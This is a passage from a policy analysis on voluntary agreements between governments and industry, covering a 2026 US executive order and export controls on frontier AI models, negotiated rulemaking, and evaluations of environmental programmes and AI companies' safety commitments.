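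Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein defended negotiated rulemaking on different grounds. They used interviews with participants in eight negotiated rules and six ordinary ones, and found that people in the negotiations were more satisfied and had learned more. Negotiation may therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't save time or reduce lawsuits.

The EPA's rule on cleaner petrol shows how a government can depart from an agreement. Oil refiners, ethanol producers, environmental groups and state officials agreed on the rule's outline in 1991. In October 1992, weeks before an election, President George H. W. Bush announced a concession to ethanol that was not in the agreement. The Clinton administration then required refiners to get some of their fuel additives from renewable sources, which mostly meant ethanol. Oil companies sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the requirement in 1995.

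In *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996), a federal appeals court held that nobody could enforce an agency's promise to follow the consensus reached in these talks. Companies that service student loans had complained that an Education Department official promised to follow any consensus unless there were compelling reasons not to, and that the department then proposed something else. Judge Richard Posner thought that enforcing such a promise would hand the department's authority to the industry it regulated. Courts refuse to bind agencies partly to protect the public, but their refusal also makes an agency's offer worth less.

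### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration's attempt to examine frontier models before release ran into most of these problems within four months. In May 2026, officials had a draft executive order ready, and the White House asked the heads of five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to attend the signing on 21 May (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). The draft gave the government no mandatory powers, yet a few last-minute calls were enough to stop it.

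Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks persuaded the White House to call off the signing of the order, with help from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI supported the order. Gizmodo reported that more than 60 conservative leaders, including Trump's longtime ally Steve Bannon, had urged him to sign it. Officials could not deliver the arrangement they had prepared because the president had not settled on it.

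Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a leaked draft of 22 May, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the period for government review had fallen from 90 days in the unsigned draft to 30.

The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to write a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for government access. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", so the public might wait even longer.

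Three provisions determine how much the government promised:

- Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.
- Section 5(a) leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact.
- Section 5(c) denies everyone any right to enforce the order against the government.

Section 3(c) therefore offers developers less protection than it seems. It prevents officials from using the framework as authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not restrict powers they already have under other laws. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to lead the work and only had to consult the Commerce Department. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its own powers to restrict a frontier model.

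### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a limited group. The two models had the same underlying abilities, but Mythos had fewer restrictions. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found that this bypass gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities.

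On 12 June, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company said that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick.

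Anthropic and the government disagree about what led the government to act. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had damaged trust and that the company had not taken the concerns seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had called without giving details and asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the June order. If so, Anthropic had to satisfy a process whose rules were not due for another seven weeks.

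Anthropic also said the US government had joined others in testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. This cooperation did not prevent a ban three days after launch. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, said the department had not put the letter through interagency review and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

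The government's legal position was uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the action unprecedented. The department had treated remote use of software as outside export control in published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had that power. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic and the department could not settle by agreement whether the order was lawful.

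Several agencies had a say in lifting the restrictions, including the Pentagon, which was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, it had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" because Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. On 27 June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that other agencies thought Fable could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to agree. The commerce and treasury secretaries, Howard Lutnick and Scott Bessent, had been trying to calm the dispute.

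On 26 June, Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos again but kept the right to change the terms, according to a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed, so Anthropic could lose access to its market even if it kept every promise.

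### The talks before GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. The White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the government's first such request to an American AI company before a launch. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

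OpenAI agreed. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 June, it called the limited release a short-term step towards wider access and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". About 20 companies received access first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Government testers examined the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer their questions. The model became widely available on 9 July.

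| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after public release | Before release |
| Instrument | Binding letter | Request |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody | About 20 companies at first |
| Time until wide access | 19 days | 13 days |

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rested entirely with the companies. That is what the June order promised, but it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's wish for approval from every relevant agency.

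Both sides could still claim that the process had worked. Altman called it "very productive" and expected to improve it next time. OpenAI got its wide release within about two weeks, roughly when Altman had told staff to hope for it, so the officials had in effect kept their side. Anthropic hoped its own cooperation with the government would lead to systematic rules for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). These remarks are weak evidence that the companies were satisfied, since both were preparing to sell shares and had good reason not to offend officials who could delay their next product.

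### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It did not publish the text, although the June order had classified only the hacking test and its threshold, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. The next day officials showed the framework to company representatives, who could not scan or photograph it.

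Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of the framework's terms from people familiar with the meeting. It covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but apparently defines neither condition. A developer may submit such a model for up to 30 days, preferably shortly before launch. During that time, the developer must keep the model in a secure setting and limit its own staff's access. This would usefully restrict internal use, which most earlier proposals overlooked.

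The framework does not appear to cover models with open weights. Some developers of these models worried that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval, while others saw an advantage in fewer hurdles. That also leaves out the strongest Chinese open models, which worry many of the same officials.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that companies were working largely from memory. They did not know how to approach the government, who would examine their models, or exactly which models were covered. The final text also had no process for reporting incidents publicly. Yicai's report added that nobody was in overall charge, since the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, shared the lead with Bessent and Lutnick.

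A developer cannot hold officials to terms it has no copy of, and outsiders cannot tell whether one company got easier treatment than another. Keeping the hacking test secret is reasonable, because publishing it could help developers train for it or show attackers what a model can do. Secrecy is harder to justify for the list of responsible officials or the deadline for their answer.

Critics with different politics objected to the arrangement. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the Frontier Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and for the basis of the controls on Anthropic.

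### What "voluntary" means when the government can block a release

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI distinguished its case from Anthropic's by calling it voluntary. It was voluntary in the sense used here, because no law required OpenAI to limit its release, whereas Anthropic was under a legal order. But when OpenAI received the request, the best models from Anthropic, its main rival, had been offline for almost two weeks. Anthropic had also received a request before the order. According to Bove, citing Politico, the order came after Amodei resisted calls to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

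Kessler made the connection openly at the July hearing. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described this to Yicai as a system of "soft compliance" in which companies could not really refuse.

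The government's power over a release resembles licensing, as the Center for American Progress says. But an ordinary licensing system would be better for developers in some ways, because it normally has published criteria, one responsible body and a right of appeal.

#### Whether pressure makes later agreements easier

The Commerce Department acted within three days of a release, so even a developer that cares only about the next few months has reason to cooperate. Consistent with this, Anthropic promised early access to its future models, OpenAI accepted a delay it disliked, and the companies at the August meeting agreed to the framework.

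A threat of punishment gives a developer a reason to cooperate only if cooperating makes punishment less likely. Suppose a ban would last 20 days, and each day lost to a ban or a voluntary delay harms the developer equally. If refusing a request carries a 60 per cent chance of a ban and cooperating carries a 10 per cent chance, cooperating saves the developer 10 days on average, so it would accept a voluntary delay of up to 10 days. If cooperating still carries a 40 per cent chance of a ban, the developer would accept a delay of only up to 4 days.

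What Anthropic's rivals learn will therefore depend on whose account of what happened in June they believe. If they think Anthropic ignored a serious warning, they will learn to respond quickly, and the controls will have made later agreements easier. If they think Anthropic had cooperated and officials acted on a minor flaw, they will conclude that cooperation offers little protection. The GPT-5.6 talks support the more hopeful reading, since OpenAI cooperated and was able to release the model.

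Pressure may also make developers less candid. A company that finds a weakness in its own safeguards, or in a rival's, now knows that reporting it could get a product taken off the market. Officials therefore have good reason to agree in advance which findings justify a ban. Otherwise, a developer may prefer to fix a problem quietly.

The threat could also weaken with use. A court might rule that export law does not cover remote access to a model, which would remove the government's main means of pressure. During the ban, some customers switched to other suppliers, including cheaper Chinese ones, and some European lawmakers cited the American "kill switch" as a reason for Europe to build its own systems. If foreign customers leave, American developers lose sales and officials lose influence over which models those customers use.

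Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute makes the process transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". This concedes more than anything in the June order, but the officials who negotiated with Anthropic could not accept it on those terms because only Congress can pass such a statute.

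## What signatories did after signing

A government that can't guarantee its own side of a bargain may still gain from an agreement if firms usually do what they promise. The longest record comes from pollution programmes with little or no penalty for failure. Members usually met their targets, but much of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Researchers can check whether AI companies published what they said they would, but they don't yet have a good way to tell how much the promises improved safety.

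### Estimating the baseline

Suppose the members of a scheme cut their emissions by 40 per cent in five years. That cut alone is weak evidence of the scheme's effect, because prices, technology and other laws also changed in that time. The effect is the difference between what members emitted and their baseline, which is what they would have emitted without the scheme. Nobody can observe the baseline, so researchers usually estimate it from firms that did not join. If those firms cut their emissions by 30 per cent, the scheme appears to account for the other 10 percentage points.

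Even those 10 points may have nothing to do with the scheme, because firms choose whether to join, a problem economists call selection. A firm that already plans to replace an old plant can sign up at no extra cost and take credit for the result. Selection can also make a scheme look less effective than it is, if heavy polluters join because they most need the goodwill and then find cuts hard to make.

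One remedy is to compare members only with non-members of similar size, industry and past emissions. This accounts for recorded differences, but not for hidden ones such as a manager's unpublished plans. Another method is to estimate how likely each firm was to join, then use that estimate to adjust the comparison of emissions for hidden differences. Ideally, this requires a factor that affected joining but had no other influence on emissions, such as the date a firm received its invitation. Such factors are hard to find, and even invitation dates may not qualify, because agencies tend to invite the largest polluters first.

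Non-members can also be a poor guide to what members would have done without the agreement. If firms join a scheme to head off a law, the same threat may lead other firms to improve their practices too. The comparison then makes the agreement look useless, even though the threat of a law changed how both groups behaved.

### The 33/50 programme

Researchers have studied the American 33/50 programme more than any other scheme. The EPA began it in 1991 to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that the EPA invited 10,167 firms and 1,294 accepted, or about one in eight. Those that joined had produced 59 per cent of the releases in 1990. Members had to file a plan for reducing their emissions but faced no penalty for missing their targets or dropping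 out.

The EPA declared success. Releases had halved by 1994, a year early. Between 1990 and 1996 they fell by 52 per cent, while releases of other toxic chemicals that firms had to report fell by 25 per cent.

Two features of the programme made these figures look better than they should. First, two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty already required countries to phase them out. Without them, the fall from 1990 to 1996 was 45 per cent. Second, the EPA measured its targets from 1988, three years before it invited any firms to join. In Innes and Sam's sample of manufacturers, the firms that stayed out had cut their releases by 35.5 per cent between 1988 and 1990, so they had passed the 1992 target before the programme existed.

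Comparing members with non-members does not settle the matter either, because the answer depends on which firms a researcher includes. The table adds figures from Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*

| Firms compared | Period | Members' cut | Non-members' cut | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms reporting releases | 1990–96 | 59% | 43% | EPA |
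| All firms in the EPA's programme records | 1991–95 | 42% | 30% | Vidovic and Khanna |
| Firms with publicly traded shares | 1991–95 | 42% | 44% | Vidovic and Khanna |
| Average firm in a sample of manufacturers | 1991–95 | 50% | 34% | Innes and Sam |

#### Why the evaluations disagree

In the first major evaluation, *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, M. Khanna and Damon (1999) studied chemical companies and found that the programme had reduced members' releases, by less than 19 per cent on Innes and Sam's reading. But in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and N. Khanna (2007) studied 19 industry groups and attributed the decline to a trend independent of the programme. The effect found in the 1999 study disappeared once they controlled for year-to-year changes that affected all firms.

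Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) used plant-level data, left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals, and found no apparent reductions from the programme in several important industries.

Innes and Sam also allowed for yearly trends and corrected for selection, yet they found the largest effect. They followed 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995 and estimated that joining cut a member's releases by more than 45 per cent of their 1990 level. Between 70 and 85 per cent of this effect came in 1992, the first full year.

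That is very fast for a programme that asked firms to write a plan. Members may have found easy savings once they looked for them. But the same pattern would appear if firms joined in 1991 because they already had cuts under way, and a selection correction removes that effect only if the statistical model captures those intentions. Future members had, however, cut their releases by only 18.5 per cent from 1988 to 1990, about half as much as the firms that stayed out. This counts against the second explanation, because it means that members were not simply the firms closest to the target.

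Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 study made a narrower comparison, among 2,034 plants belonging to companies that had joined. Of these plants, 126 had also made their own commitment to the EPA. Releases fell by 46 per cent at those 126 and by 43 per cent at the others. After statistical adjustment, the plants' own commitments had no detectable effect.

This doesn't show that the whole programme failed, because the plants without their own commitment still belonged to companies that had made one. If head offices had pushed every plant equally hard, the study would find no difference however well the programme worked. In a similar plant-level study, Bi and Khanna (2009) also included plants whose parent companies had not joined, and found that participation reduced releases.

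The unit of measurement matters too. Innes and Sam counted pounds of pollution, weighted by toxicity, whereas Vidovic and Khanna used logarithms, which measure proportional change. Suppose one plant cuts its releases from 100 tonnes to 50, and nine small plants stay at 1 tonne each. Total releases fall by 46 per cent, but the average plant's cut is only 5 per cent. A programme that worked mainly on a few large polluters would therefore look much more effective in Innes and Sam's figures than in Vidovic and Khanna's.

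Members may also have been rewarded with lighter regulatory scrutiny, although the EPA said they would get no relief from ordinary enforcement. Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 joining had reduced inspections of a member's plants by 26 to 37 per cent, depending on the method, and the chance of enforcement action by 44 per cent. Companies that had faced more inspections and enforcement before 1991 were also more likely to join. If this is right, the most favourable evidence for 33/50 comes from a programme that did reward firms for joining. Vidovic and Khanna found no effect at individual plants, which they chose to study because a plant gained little from making its own promise, so their result and the favourable evidence could both be correct.

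The programme probably did change some habits. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* found that members were 38 per cent more likely than non-members to adopt practices that prevent pollution. But estimates of how much the programme cut emissions range from nothing to almost half, so the EPA's 52 per cent is not a reliable measure of the effect of a voluntary agreement.

### Responsible Care and Climate Challenge

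Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme, reached the United States in 1988, a few years after a gas leak at an American-owned plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American trade association made its codes of practice a condition of membership but left companies to assess their own compliance.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members up to 1996, adjusting for the size and type of each plant. Members started dirtier than similar companies and improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that a programme without explicit sanctions attracts firms that want its good reputation but do not intend to do the work. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), using data up to 2001, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent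 compared with similar non-member plants.

In a separate study, the same two researchers found a much better result for accidents, estimating that membership reduced a plant's likelihood of an accident by about two thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and can kill its staff, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. A programme with no sanctions may therefore work well where it teaches firms to protect themselves. This suggests that AI developers may be more likely to keep promises to protect their models from theft, which would also hurt them, than promises to prevent harm to strangers.

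In the mid-2000s the American association began to require outside auditors to certify each member's management system, so a company could no longer pass by filling in its own form. This made it harder to join and do nothing. But the auditors confirm only that a company has procedures and follows them, and a company can do both while its emissions rise. The September 2026 accord on AI, which is too new to evaluate, has auditors check something similar.

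Climate Challenge was one of the voluntary programmes that followed the defeat of Clinton's energy tax. Electric utilities agreed with the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions, and each wrote its own pledge. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010) studied the large investor-owned utilities from 1995 to 2000 and found that members as a whole did not reduce their emissions significantly more than non-members. Utilities that joined early, which tended to be under more political pressure, did make real cuts, but those that joined late did much less and shared the credit.

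It made sense for the late joiners to do little, because others had already built the programme's good reputation and nobody would expel a member for that. An AI agreement that adds signatories every few months could have the same problem, even if its founders are sincere.

*Study* (2008), an article in the trade magazine Environmental Protection, reported a broader test. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined the results of nine earlier evaluations of American programmes and found disappointing performance. Darnall blamed companies that took credit without following the goals. She also blamed weak goals, since a non-member with a demanding target of its own can easily do better than a member with an easy one.

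The OECD's 2003 review reached a similar conclusion about rich countries generally. Firms had met most of the targets in voluntary approaches, but the review found only a few cases in which the environment had improved significantly more than it would have anyway.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Nobody has produced an estimate for AI like those for 33/50. American law requires factories to report their toxic releases, but no register records how much danger each AI model creates. Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because almost every leading American developer signed the 2023 commitments (xAI did not). They have instead studied the simpler question of whether companies did what they committed to do.

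*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each worth one point or none. A company got the point only if its own published documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The evidence runs to the end of 2024.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence.

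Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. The three indicators were secure storage, a programme to detect insiders who might steal the weights, and limits on which staff could access them. Wang and colleagues put the average at 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has full marks in the detailed tables and none in the text. On either figure, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point.

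The good scores on some commitments are less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92 per cent on watermarking, which means marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. But half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those companies got full marks because they had nothing to watermark. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average falls to about 47 per cent. Every company also got the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies would do anyway to attract customers.

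Some of the promises that companies kept did cost them something:

- OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a government institute access to their models, and they were the only companies to get the point for sharing information with government.
- The same two were the only ones to show that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk on the White House list.
- Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI offered rewards to outsiders who found flaws in their AI systems and got full marks for it. Eight companies got nothing.

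The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. This resembles the split between early and late joiners in Climate Challenge, and selection is an obvious explanation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. The White House began with companies that built frontier models and had safety teams. Several of the September signatories mainly sold business software, so a promise to protect the weights of a frontier model made little sense for them.

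The scores do not show that signing changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models for dangerous abilities before July 2023, and might well have scored close to 80 per cent without any commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that each signatory publish a report after six months on what it did for each commitment, partly to show whether the promise changed its actions.

### The Seoul commitments

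At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework that set out the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would stay below them. If it could not do so, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Freshfields, a law firm, notes that companies were to give details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later.

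#### Who published a framework

Anyone can check whether a signatory has kept its promise to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 published policies in 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories had not kept the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

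The newest check is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Seven outside experts used evidence up to 3 June to grade nine companies from A to F in six areas. The table shows the status of the Seoul promise beside the grades for safety frameworks and overall performance. Zhipu AI now calls itself Z.ai.

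| Company | Signed | Framework | Framework grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published, mostly in operation | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published, partly in operation | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, partly in operation | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Published, mostly in operation | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Published, partly in operation | D | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | None | D− | D− |
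| Mistral | Yes | None | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | None | F | F |

More than two years after the summit, Mistral and Z.ai had not published what they promised. They average 0.61 on the index's numerical scale, which runs up to 4.3, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which promised nothing, average 0.67. Four companies are too few to prove much, but in this group an outsider could not predict how a company would behave from whether it had signed.

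Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give one to the European regulator. Sharing it with the regulator would help officials but would not fulfil the Seoul promise to publish.

#### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere's lowest at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

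Stelling and colleagues accept that such low scores may be natural in a young field. But they also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied its rivals' best practice on each criterion. Companies therefore can't explain most of the gap by saying that nobody knows how to do better.

The wording often leaves the important decisions open, so a company can release almost any model without violating its framework. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 have no role for internal auditors, and it is often unclear who could veto a release.

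Several companies also judge their own risks against those of their competitors. Suppose a framework allows a release if the new model adds no more than 10 per cent to the danger from models already available. If five releases in a row each add the full 10 per cent, the danger rises by 61 per cent without any company breaking its commitment.

The Seoul text has a similar weakness, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and the summer of 2026. Revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, and some versions were stricter on some points. But a company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it before it becomes inconvenient.

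The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous (the earlier section on competition describes Anthropic's change). OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, and reviewers thought Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Frameworks have grown longer and more detailed, but the promise to pause, which would be the hardest to keep, has become weaker.

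### From documents to conduct

There is less evidence about what companies actually did. The index gives its highest marks for risk assessment to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which test their models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders test them too and pay people to find flaws, as all three had promised in 2023. xAI published the framework it had promised, but reviewers found no procedure connecting the framework's thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

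Even the leaders left gaps in their testing. None of the nine had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index examined. In such a trial, some volunteers attempt a dangerous task (or a safe imitation of it) with the model's help and others attempt it without, to measure how much the model helps. OpenAI also told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after the model had been widely used inside the company. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model. Whether OpenAI broke that promise depends on whether "deploying" includes use by its own staff, which the text does not define. This omission is serious because the summer's incidents involved unreleased models.

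Companies also promised in 2023 to share information about risks with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to do so in 2025, and the forum announced in February 2026 that they had shared information of the kinds the agreement covered. It did not say which companies had shared what. The companies may have kept this promise well, but outsiders have only the forum's statement as evidence.

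The clearest case of a company keeping a costly promise is OpenAI's pause in August 2026, after the index closed. Anthropic paused without a written promise, and OpenAI might have done the same, but the promise gave OpenAI's staff an agreed point at which to act and gave critics a text to hold the company to.

### Objections to the scores

Companies can fairly object that outside scorers see only what is public. A developer may protect its weights extremely well but not disclose how, because the details would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that most of the 2023 commitments did not require companies to publish evidence. The low score for weight security may therefore reflect secrecy more than neglect. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to earn two of the three points, so companies can evidently disclose some information without compromising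 security.

Vague promises, by contrast, raise scores. Because the White House had never defined success, Wang and colleagues awarded points for any constructive step. The companies had promised to "protect children", and Meta got the point for working with child-protection charities, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse undetectable. The two errors do not cancel out, because scores are likely to be too low where companies have good reason for secrecy and too high where a promise means little.

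The scores also depend on the scorers' judgement. The two people who scored each company for Wang and colleagues disagreed at first on about a quarter of the 480 decisions. That much disagreement makes the three-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic unreliable, but not the 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple.

Another problem with the index is that its 37 indicators include signing the Seoul commitments and answering the institute's own questionnaire, so a company can improve its grade a little without becoming any safer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers add their own safety controls. That is a reasonable complaint about some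 indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework, since Meta and Nvidia have published theirs while releasing open-weight models.

Stelling and colleagues used different criteria and scorers but reached similar results, ranking Anthropic first and finding even the best frameworks vague about who makes decisions. The agreement between the two assessments makes the institute's bias less of a concern, although the index drew on evidence and indicators from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues work.

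#### Slow effects

Defenders of voluntary agreements can argue that a score taken after one or two years misses their longer-term effects. In Wildeford's account, described at the start, companies try out a practice, others copy it, and courts or legislators eventually require it. Safety frameworks have followed this path quickly. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, the Seoul signatories promised their own in May 2024, and by the end of 2025 both the European Union and California had written frameworks into their rules. Legislators probably could not have done that so soon if no company had written one. This is probably the best evidence that the AI agreements achieved something, and none of the scores measures it.

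It also makes the scores harder to interpret. According to the institute, five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and America approached. Some of the improvement between 2024 and 2026 is therefore due to the coming laws rather than the promise made in Seoul. Researchers who studied 33/50 had the same difficulty separating the program's effect from that of the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals.

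Practices can also fade if no law follows. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* followed about 12,000 American plants until 2013, long after the 33/50 programme ended in 1995. During the programme, members were quicker than other plants to produce less toxic waste, which is the more thorough change, and to recycle or treat what they produced. Afterwards, only the difference in recycling and treatment lasted, and members moved away from recycling towards treatment.

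Companies' 2026 frameworks described risks and tests better than their 2024 frameworks did, but were weaker on when a company must stop. A law that copied industry practice by only requiring developers to publish a framework and follow it would hold them to those weaker commitments on stopping.

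## Agreements backed by law

Members of the 33/50 programme and Responsible Care lost little if they broke their promises. In several European countries, a firm that refused to sign an agreement with the government, or signed and did nothing, faced a tax or permit rule that was already law. The Netherlands, Denmark and Britain each ran such a scheme, with quite different results. Europe's carmakers promised to meet a very clear target, but no law backed the promise, and they missed it.

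### Dutch covenants and factory permits

The Dutch environmental plan of 1989 set national targets, which officials divided among industries and then among firms. Kuijjer explains that large firms had to write their own environmental plans, which the authorities had to check and approve. In return, according to Chemical and Engineering News' *Dutch plan sets environmental targets for chemical industry*, the government promised not to change its requirements unilaterally while the targets were in effect, so managers could include them in long-term investment plans.

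The Dutch also made covenants on energy use, in which industry promised to improve its energy efficiency by 20 per cent between 1989 and 2000. A government agency, Novem, listed the measures that would pay for themselves in each industry, and each industry's target was based on that list. Oil refiners had to improve by 10 per cent and Philips' lighting business by 25 per cent. Each company then wrote an energy plan and reported its results every year to Novem, which checked the figures and kept them confidential.

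A company that missed its target got extra technical help, not a fine. But if it failed to write a plan or report its results, the government could drop it from the covenant. A dropped company had to meet the energy rules in the ordinary permit system, from which members were exempt.

About 1,250 sites, which used roughly 90 per cent of Dutch industry's energy, took part in the covenants and improved their efficiency by 22.3 per cent. An evaluation in 2002 found that the covenants were largely or wholly responsible for 30 to 40 per cent of the savings, which is about 7 to 9 percentage points of the improvement. Firms would probably have made most of the rest anyway, for example when they replaced old equipment.

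Industry's total emissions of carbon dioxide were no lower in 2000 than in 1990, because production had grown. If a factory uses 20 per cent less energy per unit but makes 25 per cent more units, its total energy use doesn't change. A promise about the risk from each AI model would have the same weakness if developers released more models.

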